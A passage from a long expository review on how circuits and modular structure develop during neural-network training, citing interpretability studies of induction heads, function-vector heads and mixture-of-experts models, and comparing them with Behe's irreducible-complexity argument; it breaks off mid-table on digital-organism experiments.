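In checkpoints of OLMo-2, copying labels appeared first, then withholding an answer, and finally retrieval by type, which appeared only in the 7-billion-parameter model. Gao and Gao also trained a small transformer from scratch, which developed the same parts but formed the gate only when training penalised retrieval. This result is more informative than the order in which the abilities appeared, because it shows that the gate's formation depended on the loss.

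The number of heads also matters for the intricacy argument. In Qwen3-4B, another model in the study, no single writer accounts for more than 5% of the effect, and ablating six writers has no more impact than ablating six random heads from the same layers. The writers and readers still depend on each other as groups, but training does not have to produce either group all at once, because each extra writer can strengthen the signal a little.

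Circuits for facts may also form in stages. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) examined trained models as they learned new facts from further training. Mover heads, one type of head involved in recalling facts, rose from almost none. The share of relation heads, another type, fell until the circuit reached a turning point, after which both stabilised. Relation heads did not necessarily disappear, since their share would shrink anyway as mover heads joined. According to Kendiukhov, related research found that models integrate new facts more efficiently when those facts connect to familiar ones. That would make sense if new circuits can use existing parts.

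### Order in time is not dependence

If induction heads appear before function-vector heads in every model, the later heads may need the earlier ones. The same order would also appear if the two were unrelated and induction heads helped with more of the training text. Similarly, in the linear networks that Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli analysed, stronger components are learned first, but removing one from the data would not delay the weaker ones.

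Parts can also depend on each other without forming one after another. In the product example, equal parts reach any threshold at the same time, although none could have grown without the others.

Ablating a part at every checkpoint shows when the model starts to use it, which can't be determined from the date the part formed alone. Quirke and colleagues used this method on Pythia 70M and found that the trigram circuit worked before it depended on the German neuron. The method does not show whether the neuron influenced how the circuit developed. To test that, researchers would have to retrain the model with the neuron switched off from the start.

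## Parts that change function or are replaced

A part that is useless alone in its present function may once have had a different one. If it first formed because the earlier function lowered the loss, the premise that isolated parts do not lower the loss is false for that part. Having one part already formed can save a lot of training, as it did in the product example when one part was supplied in advance.

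A part of a circuit can have at least four histories. Training may have strengthened it without changing its function, or reused it for a new function. It may have helped for a while and then disappeared from the circuit, or it may still be present but no longer useful.

An attention head is a fixed position in the network, so the same head can do two jobs in turn even if training completely rewrites its weights in between. This makes it easy to confuse reuse with replacement. To show reuse, researchers need evidence that the later job developed from the weights that did the earlier one.

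### From copying tokens to carrying a task

Function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task that a prompt demonstrates, may be an example of reuse. Yin and Steinhardt, in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them with induction heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head two scores:

- For the *induction score*, they showed the model 50 random tokens twice. The score is the share of attention that the head gives, during the second copy, to the token that followed the current one in the first.
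- For the *function-vector score*, they used prompts with ten solved examples of a task, such as "hot: cold, tall: short". They recorded the head's average output, then shuffled the answers ("hot: short, tall: cold") and inserted the recorded output. The score is how much this raises the probability of the right answer to a new question.

In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both the induction and function-vector scores, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. The scores were still related, since function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

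Yin and Steinhardt then followed individual heads through eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Many heads that ended as function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, comparable to those of dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction, but few could have, because function-vector heads appear long after most induction heads have formed.

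Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations. In the first, induction helps the model learn the more effective function-vector mechanism, which then replaces it. This does not explain the function-vector heads whose induction scores were low throughout. In the second, function-vector heads combine induction with another mechanism, and their induction scores fall because their attention becomes more varied. If so, function-vector heads with low induction scores should matter less, yet ablating them greatly reduced accuracy on tasks taught by example.

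Studies of fully trained models suggest that the two jobs may be closely related. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examined prompts in which every sum is one too high, such as 2 + 2 = 5. After six heads were ablated, the model went back to ordinary addition with 100% accuracy. The proposed mechanism resembles induction, except that the heads pass on the function "add one" instead of a token.

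*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested a similar link in Gemma 2-2B, using abstract patterns such as ABA and ABB. Adding a function vector to prompts without examples raised accuracy from 1% to 86% on ABA and from 11% to 89% on ABB. The researchers then ablated seven *symbolic induction heads*, which apply induction to abstract variables. Accuracy fell to 65% on ABA but stayed at 89% on ABB, so the function vector could replace at least some of what these heads supply. A head might therefore switch from one role to the other with a modest change in what it matches and copies, but neither study tracked such a change during training.

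### Training without the stepping stone

Yin and Steinhardt suggested testing the stepping-stone explanation by removing induction heads during training. Şahin and colleagues, in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, came close to this by removing most of the training signal for induction. They trained a one-billion-parameter model in the same way as Pythia, but masked the loss on the 31.7% of tokens that completed a pair already seen in the text.

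At step 5,000, the model continued repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.5% for a model with the same number of tokens masked at random. Only one of its 128 heads ever gave more than 80% of its attention to the token that induction would copy, whereas 12 did in ordinary training.

The masked model still formed function-vector heads and still needed them for tasks whose answers were not in the prompt. It learned these tasks at about the same point in training as the ordinary model. Its average accuracy over 34 tasks was 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When no example in the prompt shared the right answer, the masked model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%.

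This is good evidence that function-vector heads can develop without a full set of strong induction heads forming first, though weaker induction heads could still have helped. The run also ended at step 19,900, soon after function-vector heads usually become noticeable in Pythia, so it covers only the beginning of their growth.

Şahin and colleagues also asked why some induction-like attention survived. They took the output of an early layer at step 5,000, when the layer contained previous-token heads, and inserted it into the ordinary model with its initial random weights. The highest induction score among later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded most were among the strongest at the end of training. This supports the conjecture by Nanda and colleagues that partial circuits exist at initialisation. Previous-token heads can form for other reasons, such as joining pieces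 of words, and some later heads already have a slight tendency to use their output.

### Two strategies that share a layer

The evidence for reuse is stronger in a small model where researchers exchanged weights between checkpoints. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, adapted the character task from their clamping experiments. The model again received two labeled characters, then one of them in a different handwriting. But each of the 12,800 characters now kept the same label throughout training, so the model could use either the label in the sequence or the one stored in its weights.

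To find out which it did, they swapped the labels. Suppose that P always has label 3 in training and Q always has label 8, and the test sequence is:

P 8 Q 3 P

A model that uses *in-context learning* answers 8, because that label follows P in the sequence, while a model that has memorized the training labels answers 3. The small transformers first tended to answer 8 and later switched to 3, but they could use a memorized label only when it appeared somewhere in the sequence. Singh and colleagues call this mixed strategy *context-constrained in-weights learning*.

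In both strategies, heads in the second layer attend to the chosen label and copy it to the output. Heads in the first layer attend to the previous token during in-context learning, then switch to attending to their own position. When the researchers replaced the second-layer weights in earlier checkpoints with the final ones, the models behaved almost as before at every point after the initial plateau, so the same second-layer weights served both strategies.

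Sharing the second layer helped in-context learning to form. Singh and colleagues trained a model on sequences with newly assigned labels, so memorizing labels did not help, and its learning stalled for a long time. When they gave the model the second layer from the end of the ordinary run, it learned quickly.

That second layer had already taken part in in-context learning, so they repeated the test with weights from a model trained only on sequences that required the mixed strategy. Second layers taken after about 10 to 32 million training sequences still enabled in-context learning, but earlier and later ones did not. The heads that copy labels can therefore develop through a different strategy and then be used in an induction circuit.

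The mixed strategy did not need in-context learning to develop. When the researchers prevented first-layer heads from attending to the previous token, in-context learning never appeared, but the mixed strategy developed much as usual.

They reproduced the rise and fall of in-context learning with a simplified loss:

L = (E₁ + μ)E₂ + α|a|²|d|²

E₁ is the error of a product of three vectors, *a*, *b* and *c*, which stands for in-context learning. E₂ is the error of the product of *d*, *b* and *c*, which stands for the mixed strategy. The shared vectors *b* and *c* represent the second layer, while *a* and *d* represent the competing uses of the first layer. In the simulation, *d* has 160 entries and the other vectors have 20 each, so *d* takes longer to learn.

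The faster product forms first and brings *b* and *c* into place. If μ is above zero, only the slower product can reduce the loss to zero, so *d* eventually replaces *a*, which the last term pushes back to zero. If μ is zero, either product is good enough and the faster one stays.

In-context learning is at a disadvantage because it has to match two different drawings of a character. The simplified model led to the prediction that in-context learning would persist if both drawings were the same, and Singh and colleagues confirmed this. With identical drawings, it also showed no sign of fading in larger, 12-layer models, although it fades so slowly in those models that even the ordinary run, with different drawings, had not lost it completely.

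Ablating the finished circuit can also make the task look more complex than it is. Removing the first layer's contribution to the second layer's values reduced the accuracy of the mixed strategy from 98.7% to 59.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But a transformer with only one layer can learn the same strategy, so the two-layer network needs both layers only because of how it carries out the task.

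### Temporary circuits in meta-learning

Some circuits achieve partial accuracy and are then replaced by a different one. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on three tasks, each with its own way of labeling the same 64 items. The model saw four items with their labels and had to label another item. Copying a label from the examples would rarely work, so the model had to infer which task was in use, an ability called *in-context meta-learning*.

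With one head per layer, the model went through three phases:

| Phase | First layer attends to | Second layer attends to | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ignores the examples | The item to be labelled | The item to be labelled | 30–40% |
| 2. Uses the example labels | Labels | The item to be labelled | About 75% |
| 3. Uses items with their labels | Each label's item | Labels, now combined with their items | 100% |

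In the first phase, the model has memorized the three possible labels for an item but does not identify which task applies. The example labels help because they can rule out some of these labels. Suppose there are only two tasks, no two items share a label within a task, and the item is labelled 3 in one task and 8 in the other. If 3 appears among the examples, it belongs to a different item, so the answer must be 8.

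With *K* items, one of the four examples rules out the wrong label with probability 4/(K − 1). Otherwise the model has to guess, so its accuracy is ½ + 2/(K − 1). This gives 79% for 8 items, 63% for 16 and 56% for 32. Networks restricted to this circuit closely matched these values. The intermediate circuit's advantage over guessing therefore shrinks as the number of items grows. In the three-task experiment with 128 or 256 items, accuracy went straight from the first level to the last.

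The earlier circuits were not strictly necessary. Before training, Minegishi and colleagues removed every attention pattern except those of the final circuit, and the network reached 100% accuracy in a single jump. But this network did not have to find those patterns itself, so the experiment does not show whether the earlier circuits help an unrestricted network find them.

Extra heads can make the phases hard to see in the accuracy curve. With two heads per layer, accuracy rose smoothly while one pair of heads did not use the examples and the other developed the final circuit. The pair that developed the circuit still passed through the intermediate pattern at around step 30,000. As with the Markov-chain models, a simpler solution came first, but here the old and new solutions could coexist.

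### Parts kept, replaced and left over

Language models can keep some parts of a circuit while replacing others. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) tracked subject–verb agreement in Pythia 1B and ten training runs of Pythia 410M. Pythia 1B was already 99.0% accurate at step 2,000 and was 94.8% accurate at the end of training.

At several checkpoints, they searched for the smallest group of neurons at the subject that accounted for at least half of the model's preference for the right verb. In Pythia 1B, this group had 21 neurons at step 18,000. All 21 had been in the larger group at step 8,000, and 18 were still in the group at the end of training. In most runs, the group shrank as training continued, so each neuron in it accounted for more of the preference on average.

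The heads that carried the subject's number to the verb changed more. Two heads in layer 15 did most of this early in Pythia 1B's training, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important. The neurons gradually switched from feeding the early heads to feeding the later one, and for a time many fed both. Yao and colleagues suggest that the early circuit served as a scaffold for the later one. They measured the effect of each part by intervening at separate checkpoints, but did not retrain the model without the early heads, so this remains a hypothesis.

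Researchers can trace a part's origin more directly when the training program copies it. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) built a three-billion-parameter model by starting with four layers and repeatedly duplicating blocks of layers. Most of its strong induction heads descended from heads that were already strong at induction in the early stages.

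Some heads have no visible earlier job. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) traced a head that lowers the score of a repeated word. In a model with 160 million parameters, this head gave 0.9% of its attention to the word's second mention at training step 2,000 and 85% at step 3,000. The head was nearly inactive on this measure before it began its present job, but the measure would not detect an unrelated earlier job.

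Of the histories a part can have, being left over from an earlier stage of training is the hardest to establish. The best candidates are the companion circles in the pizza networks. The finished network hardly needs them, but they may have helped it earlier in training.

A part that has no use now may never have had one. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) followed a set of "novelty" heads through 19 checkpoints of Pythia 1.4B. Their distinctive attention pattern became stronger, but they had no important role in the tested tasks at any checkpoint. A part can also look useless because researchers test it on the wrong task. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads that were not also function-vector heads hurt performance on tasks taught by example no more than ablating random heads did, but these induction heads still helped predict tokens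 late in a passage.

Of the examples below, only the shared second layer has direct support from interventions during training:

| History | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kept and strengthened | Subject neurons in Pythia 1B | Interventions at separate checkpoints |
| Reused for a new job | Second-layer heads shared by two strategies | Weight swaps and retraining with supplied weights |
| Reused for a new job | Function-vector heads that began as induction heads | Timing only |
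| Temporary | Early agreement heads in Pythia 1B | Interventions at separate checkpoints |
| Leftover | Companion circles in pizza networks | Ablation of the finished network; earlier use is a conjecture |

### What further training changes

A finished circuit can survive a small change in the training data. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports that a 124-million-parameter model kept the same five induction heads when training moved from one collection of English web pages to another. This was a mild test, since the collections were similar and the second stage lasted only about 0.5 billion tokens.

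Training on a new task can change a circuit more, and the amount of change depends on the training method. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions in two ways. With reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, the original circuit kept more heads than it lost in most layers. With supervised training on example answers, it lost heads in every layer, especially the middle and later ones. These counts do not show whether the lost heads gained new functions.

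*Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives more direct evidence that reuse can damage an old ability. When small language models learned several tasks one after another, giving each task its own heads reduced forgetting. Reusing a head is therefore riskier when training no longer rewards its old function.

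## Whether modular structure itself appears gradually

How a single circuit forms is a separate question from how a network becomes modular. Training can join modules that already work separately, as it did with the German-text circuit in Pythia 70M. Whether modules appear gradually also depends on whether researchers measure structure or function.

### Measuring structure and function

A structural measure uses only the weights. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* treats each unit as a point in a graph and the absolute value of each weight as the strength of a connection. For a division into groups X₁, …, X_k, the *normalised cut* is

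n-cut = W(X₁)/vol(X₁) + … + W(X_k)/vol(X_k).

W(Xᵢ) is the total strength of the connections that leave group *i*. The volume, vol(Xᵢ), is the sum of the total connection strengths of the group's units. A low n-cut means the groups are well separated.

Here is an invented network with two inputs and two outputs:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Input 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

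Each unit's connections add up to 1, so any group of two has a volume of 2. If each input is grouped with the output of the same number, connections with a total strength of 0.2 link each group to the other, and the n-cut is 0.2/2 + 0.2/2 = 0.2. The opposite pairing gives 1.8. If all four weights were 0.5, both pairings would give 1.0. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives roughly the share of connection strength that runs between groups, which is 10% for the first pairing.

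The index Q is the share of connection strength that lies inside the groups minus the share expected by chance. In this network those shares are 90% and 50%, so Q = 0.4.

Researchers can measure functional modularity by ablating a group of neurons and testing which abilities decline. Suppose a network adds and spells with 95% accuracy. If ablating the group reduces addition accuracy to 20% but leaves spelling at 94%, the group is a functional module for addition. If both fall to 20%, the group is important but is not a separate module for addition.

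The two measures can disagree in either direction. Béna and Goodman's two-block networks were strongly modular in structure, but their blocks hardly specialised. Strong connections between groups can also have no effect. If two neurons always have the same activation and connect to a third with weights of +0.5 and −0.5, their effects cancel, but the n-cut still counts their combined connection strength as 1.

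### Clusters in trained weights

For *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, researchers trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons to classify handwritten digits. They divided each network into 12 groups, using an algorithm that looks for a low n-cut. As a control, they shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps the same weights but destroys their arrangement. They also *pruned* the networks, removing 90% of the weights during further training. These are averages over five networks:

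| Training | n-cut | n-cut after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.02 | 10.17 |
| With dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 |
| Ordinary, then pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 |
| With dropout, then pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 |

Networks with random starting weights had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4. Each of the 20 trained networks had a lower n-cut than all 50 of its shuffled copies, so training had arranged the weights into clusters. But the clusters were weak. About 84% of the connection strength ran between clusters after ordinary training, and 70% still did after training with dropout and pruning.

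The result also depends on the kind of network. Without regularisation or pruning, a larger convolutional network trained on small photographs was less clusterable than its shuffled copies, with an n-cut of 8.19 compared with their 3.82 (a lower n-cut means a more clusterable network). Six well-known networks trained on ImageNet were each more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies.

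Gradient updates alone did not produce the clusters, which developed only when the networks learned something. Training on 60,000 random images with random labels, which the networks could not memorise, left the n-cut at about 10.3, even after 1,000 passes through the data. With 3,000 such images, networks without dropout memorised all the labels and their n-cut fell to 10.09. The researchers measured the networks at only a few points in training, so they did not show whether the clusters appeared smoothly or in a burst.

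One hypothesis is that clusters form when parts of a network compute different things independently. In one test, networks learned to add two side-by-side digits modulo 10. These networks were more clusterable, relative to shuffled copies, than networks that saw two images of the same digit. Networks that learned both to recognize digits and to count lines were also expected to be more clusterable than networks trained on either task alone, because separate regions could handle the two kinds of image, but their n-cuts fell between those of the single-task networks.

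### Groups of neurons that settle early

*Mixture-of-experts* transformers divide their layers of neurons into blocks called *experts*, and a *router* chooses which experts process each token. In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) studied one such model, Switch Transformer, and T5, an ordinary transformer whose neurons they sorted into experts after training.

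They tested how well each neuron's activation predicted the answers to 576 yes-or-no problems about word meanings, facts and language tasks. For each problem, they took the best 1% of neurons in a layer and checked whether these were concentrated in particular experts. This is the share of Switch Transformer's experts that held significantly more of them than chance would predict:

| Type of problem | Real experts | Random groups of neurons |
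|---|---|---|
| Word meanings | 35% | 23% |
| Facts | 26% | 5% |
| Language tasks | 22% | 0.3% |

Adding noise to about 3% of T5's experts, chosen for their skill at language tasks, reduced accuracy on such tasks to chance. The experts were therefore important for these tasks, but Zhang and colleagues did not check whether unrelated abilities survived, so the result does not show that the experts were separate from the rest of the model. In Switch Transformer, they restricted the last four layers either to the experts that specialised in a task or to the others, then trained the model further on that task. The average score was 74.5 with the specialised experts and 72.8 with the others, compared with 73.2 for the unrestricted model. The other experts could therefore do almost as well after further training.

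Zhang and colleagues also trained both models from scratch, ranked the experts by skill at each checkpoint, and compared the rankings at neighbouring checkpoints. The correlation for experts reached 0.9 after about 15% of training, but individual neurons took about 75% of training to stabilise. The researchers conclude that transformers first build a coarse modular structure and then learn the functions of individual neurons.

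Averaging could produce some of this difference. If each neuron's score fluctuates independently by 10 points, the average of 100 neurons fluctuates by only 1. Random groups of neurons stabilised more slowly than the real experts, so averaging is not the whole explanation. But random groups also have nearly equal averages, so small fluctuations can easily reorder them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that experts differed from each other early on, but weaker evidence for a later period in which individual neurons specialised.

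The analysis grouped T5's neurons using the final checkpoint, so it would also miss any temporary modules. This problem does not affect Switch Transformer, whose experts are fixed from the start. Its share of specialised experts fluctuated at around 20,000 steps and took longer to settle than in T5.

### Specialisation in newer models

*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found a similar contrast in OLMoE. At the earliest checkpoint, after 20 billion tokens, the sets of important neurons overlapped by 71% within a subject domain and by 21% across domains. This gap stayed at 48 to 50 percentage points for the rest of pre-training. But the rankings of neurons by importance at the first and last checkpoints had a correlation of only 0.34. The division between domains persisted while the neurons responsible for it changed, much as the indirect-object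 algorithm in Pythia persisted while some of the heads implementing it changed.

Since the specialisation was already present at the first checkpoint, these data can't show how it arose. Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, avoided this problem by training Pythia-410M from scratch and estimating at every step which components mattered for 14 tasks. Before any learning, the components for the dominant pair of tasks overlapped 3.6 times as much as a task-independent baseline. Some of the apparent modularity in a trained model may therefore come from its architecture, or from similarities between the test prompts. Later departures from the baseline appeared only in the domain the model was learning, which suggests that training also adds specialisation.

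*Output Dilution* (2026) reports no specialisation in OLMoE at any of 11 checkpoints. Probes trained on each expert's output to detect moral content had almost equally high accuracy for all experts. This need not contradict the results on domains, because the specialised neurons may be spread over many experts, and probes also detect information that the model does not use.

"Specialisation" can also mean different things. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) distinguishes the tokens that a router sends to an expert from the tokens that the expert's output makes more likely. For example, an expert could receive mostly programming code without having a distinctive effect on the model's predictions.

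### A cost on connections

Optimizing for performance alone may not make a network modular. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved small networks that received eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. The task was to detect whether both sides contained a target pattern. A network could solve this by processing each side separately and combining the results.

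In one condition, selection depended only on performance. In the other, it also favoured networks with a low total squared length of connections, although this cost counted only 25% of the time. These are the results of 50 trials per condition after 25,000 generations:

| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
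| One unit solves the left side and another the right | 0% | 39% |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |

Clune and colleagues then searched for the best network at each combination of cost and modularity. Perfect networks existed at many levels of modularity, which explains why selection for performance did not favour modules. The perfect networks with the lowest cost were modular, so selection for low cost favoured modules.

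Networks with a high Q were not always divided by function, as the table shows. The cost also raised Q on a task that needed information from all the pixels at once and so had no natural division. Where the task could be divided, however, the modules were useful. When the task changed from "both sides" to "either side", networks that had evolved with the cost needed a median of 3 generations to adapt, compared with 65 for the others.

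Results under gradient descent are mixed. Clune and colleagues cite an earlier study in which one learning algorithm produced more modular networks when it also minimised connection length, but other researchers could not replicate this with different algorithms. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* tested an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute size of every weight to the loss. In unpruned digit classifiers, the penalty lowered the n-cut from 10.02 to 9.06, but copies of these networks with shuffled weights had an n-cut of 6.50, so the penalty changed the sizes of the weights without arranging them into modules.

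Connection length is probably not the missing factor, because Clune and colleagues got similar results when they counted connections instead of measuring their length. The task may matter more. Networks that learned to compute 512 polynomials from a few shared terms had an n-cut of 6.67 after the L1 penalty and pruning, compared with 8.47 for shuffled copies.

A more direct method penalized a quantity that is low when a network divides easily. This reduced the n-cut of small pruned networks from 7.11 to 5.51, but their test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%.

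A trained network can also inherit modules from its starting weights. The researchers assigned each hidden neuron at random to one of ten groups, multiplied the weights between groups by 0.6 and strengthened those within groups. After ordinary training and pruning, these networks had an n-cut of 5.75 instead of 8.88, and almost the same accuracy. The groups were unrelated to the task, so a structural module in a trained network did not necessarily form because it was useful. The method had much less effect in convolutional networks.

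### One image, two routes

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that produce the same output but came about in different ways. The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. A small network generated each picture by taking each pixel's position and returning its colour. Because a network's entire behaviour was a single picture, the researchers could also draw each neuron's activation as a picture.

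Their main example is an image of a skull. They converted the evolved network into an equivalent layered one, then trained a second network with the same architecture from random weights, using gradient descent, to reproduce the image. The two networks' outputs looked identical.

In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and different neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only in the output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns. Changing one weight in the evolved network could open the mouth or close an eye, while changing one in the trained network distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the evolved network's organisation *unified* and *factored*, because it represents each regularity once and keeps independent features apart. They call the trained network's organisation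 *fractured* and *entangled*.

They attribute the difference partly to the order of learning. The evolved skull's ancestors were first symmetric and then looked like a face, so each step could build on the previous one. The other network was trained by gradient descent to produce the skull directly, and it apparently learned the two sides separately. Both networks changed in small steps, but only the evolved one passed through forms that gave it a reusable structure.

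The comparison shows that networks with the same output can be organised differently inside, but it can't isolate the effect of how each network reached that output. Picbreeder also used a different search algorithm, started with tiny networks that grew, and relied on human choices. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that used the same type of evolutionary algorithm with Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that pursuing a fixed target matters more than using gradient descent. The detailed evidence covers only three of the thousands of pictures on the site (the skull, a butterfly and an apple). The suggestion that language models have the same problem remains an analogy, supported mostly by their inconsistent behaviour on similar tasks.

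Follow-up work suggests that gradient descent can produce more organised features under other conditions. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the wiring of an evolved network, reset its adjustable weights and trained it by gradient descent. The network developed partly organised features, many of them symmetric. They also took a dense trained network and repeatedly removed neurons that resembled others, retraining the rest each time. This cut the number of weights from 5,477 to 343 and left clearer features. Other pruning methods that kept the same number of weights did not make the features clearer.

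Do and colleagues scored networks by changing one weight at a time and using an image-reading model to check whether the picture still showed the same object. The score peaked at a different depth for each picture. But a weight that has no effect on the picture also passes this test, so a high score does not prove that the network has useful modules.

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) kept gradient descent but changed the loss. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's activations, and rewarded the first for activations that were easy to reconstruct. The first network's features for the butterfly became more regular, so regular features may not require an open-ended search.

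In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) repeatedly retrained both kinds of network on part of a picture, first towards a variation and then back to the original. The evolved networks preserved the rest of the picture better, provided the variation suited their existing organisation. Lehman and Stanley also co-wrote the original comparison and the study by Sheppard and colleagues, so neither follow-up is independent support for the original comparison.

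### How separable circuits are in real models

Structural separation can be weak in the ImageNet networks. In VGG-16, about 65% of the connection strength is between the 12 groups. The share is only 34% in ResNet-50, but it is 35% in shuffled copies of that network, so almost none of ResNet-50's greater separation comes from how training arranged the weights.

Functional separation is clearer but still partial. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted the neurons of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct into groups with recognisable subjects, such as programming. With 20 groups instead of 10, the programming group split into more specialised ones, so the number of modules depends partly on the level of detail chosen. Groups for linguistics and translation lay where other groups met, which may mean that they contribute to several abilities. Zhang and colleagues likewise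 found that some neurons were useful for both factual and task problems.

Researchers can identify a circuit by its function, but they should expect it to share some neurons with other circuits. Training can strengthen a shared neuron for one ability before that neuron contributes to another.

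## Claims that a mechanism could not have been built step by step

The intricacy argument about circuits has premises similar to those of an older argument about living things. In his 1996 book *Darwin's Black Box*, the biochemist Michael Behe argued that random mutation and natural selection could not have built some of the machinery inside cells. He accepted that species share common ancestors, but concluded that an intelligent designer had made this machinery. Biologists overwhelmingly reject that conclusion, and many of the replies to Behe also apply to the argument about circuits.

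### Irreducible complexity

Behe calls a system *irreducibly complex* if it has several well-matched, interacting parts and effectively stops working when it loses any one of them. His usual illustration is a mousetrap, which catches nothing without its spring, hammer or platform. One of his biological examples is the flagellum, the rotating tail that many bacteria use to swim. It needs a paddle, a rotor and a motor. He argues that a precursor without one of these parts would not have worked, so natural selection could not have favoured it for swimming.

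This argument covers only direct routes, in which a system improves while keeping the same function and mechanism. Behe accepts that an indirect route is possible, but he thinks it becomes very unlikely as a system gets more complex. TalkDesign, a website critical of intelligent design, objects that he merely asserts this improbability, even though most features of living things evolved indirectly.

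Behe (2001), in *Reply to My Critics*, concedes a weakness in his definition of irreducible complexity. The definition concerns removing a part from a working system, whereas evolution has to bring the parts together. Ablating part of a finished circuit has the same limitation.

Behe also makes a fair point about his critics' evidence. The biologist Kenneth Miller had cited experiments in which Barry Hall deleted a gene that the bacterium *E. coli* needs to digest lactose, and the bacteria evolved a replacement. Behe points out that the rest of the system was still there, that the replacement enzyme could already digest lactose slightly, and that Hall had to add a chemical to switch on another part. The same caution applies to neural network circuits, because repairing a nearly complete circuit is much easier than building one from nothing.

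### How a part becomes necessary

A finished system may have lost a part that once supported it. TalkOrigins, another website that answers arguments against evolution, gives the example of a bridge made of three stones side by side. Someone lays a long stone across the top and then takes out the middle one. The bridge works at every stage, but the finished bridge collapses if any of its three remaining stones is removed. Someone who saw only the finished bridge would not know about the middle stone, and a researcher who traces a circuit's final parts back through training can likewise miss a temporary part.

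A part can also start as an improvement and become essential later. The geneticist H. J. Muller suggested this in 1918, and Orr, in *Darwin v. Intelligent Design (Again)*, uses the idea against Behe. Suppose part A does a job badly and part B helps it. If A then changes to rely on B, the system needs both. Orr compares this to revising a computer program one line at a time. The program works after every revision, yet by the end it may need every line, and the final version may not show the order in which the programmer wrote them.

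Behe replied by narrowing his definition to systems that *necessarily* have several parts. Under this definition, Orr's example does not count, because part A could once do the job alone. But the change makes irreducible complexity harder to demonstrate, because removing parts one at a time shows that this system needs them, not that every system for the job would. John McDonald's *A reducibly complex mousetrap* makes a similar point by showing working traps with fewer parts, which he presents as a logical argument and not as a model of evolution.

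In *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine* (2012), Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues reconstructed the evolution of a ring of proteins in a pump that moves protons across membranes. The ring needs three kinds of protein in fungi but only two in most other organisms. The extra kind arose when a gene was duplicated and the proteins made by the two copies then lost different abilities to bind to their neighbours. Each protein could now fill only some positions in the ring, so the pump needed both. Putting one historical mutation from each copy into reconstructed ancestral proteins was enough to create this dependence.

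The pump gained no apparent new function. *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* (2021), a review of such cases, says that the added complexity may have neither helped nor harmed the organism. It contrasts this with haemoglobin, where the step from two units to four immediately brought useful new properties. Two attention heads could come to depend on each other as the pump's proteins did. Suppose both heads copy names and numbers. If one gradually specialises in names and the other in numbers, the model ends up needing both, though its output need not change at any point.

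Finally, a part may once have had a different function. Feathers may first have kept animals warm and only later helped them fly. Orr doubts that evolution often recruits several finished parts at once for a new function, which he compares to hoping that half a car's transmission will suddenly help with the airbag. It is more plausible that a single part changes function, as the shared second layer did in the network experiments by Singh and colleagues.

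All these histories produce a system that fails when it loses a part. The failure shows that the system needs the part now, but not that the part was useless before.

### Digital organisms

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested this claim in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), using computer programs that copied themselves, mutated and competed for processing time. The ancestor had 50 instructions and could only copy itself. Its descendants ran faster if they performed any of nine logic functions on 32-bit strings.

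The hardest function, EQU, outputs 1 wherever its two inputs agree. This is the parity task with two relevant bits, repeated at 32 positions. Here is a version with four positions:

| | Bits | Factor by which it speeds up the program |
|---|---|---|
| Input A | 1100 | |
| Input B | 1010 | |
| A AND B (both are 1) | 1000 | 4 |
| A NOR B (neither is 1) | 0001 | 16 |
| A EQU B (both are the same) | 1001 | 32 |

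EQU outputs 1 whenever AND or NOR does, so a program that already computes those two has most of what it needs to compute EQU. An output with even one wrong bit earned no credit for EQU.

The researchers then changed which functions earned a reward:

| Functions rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
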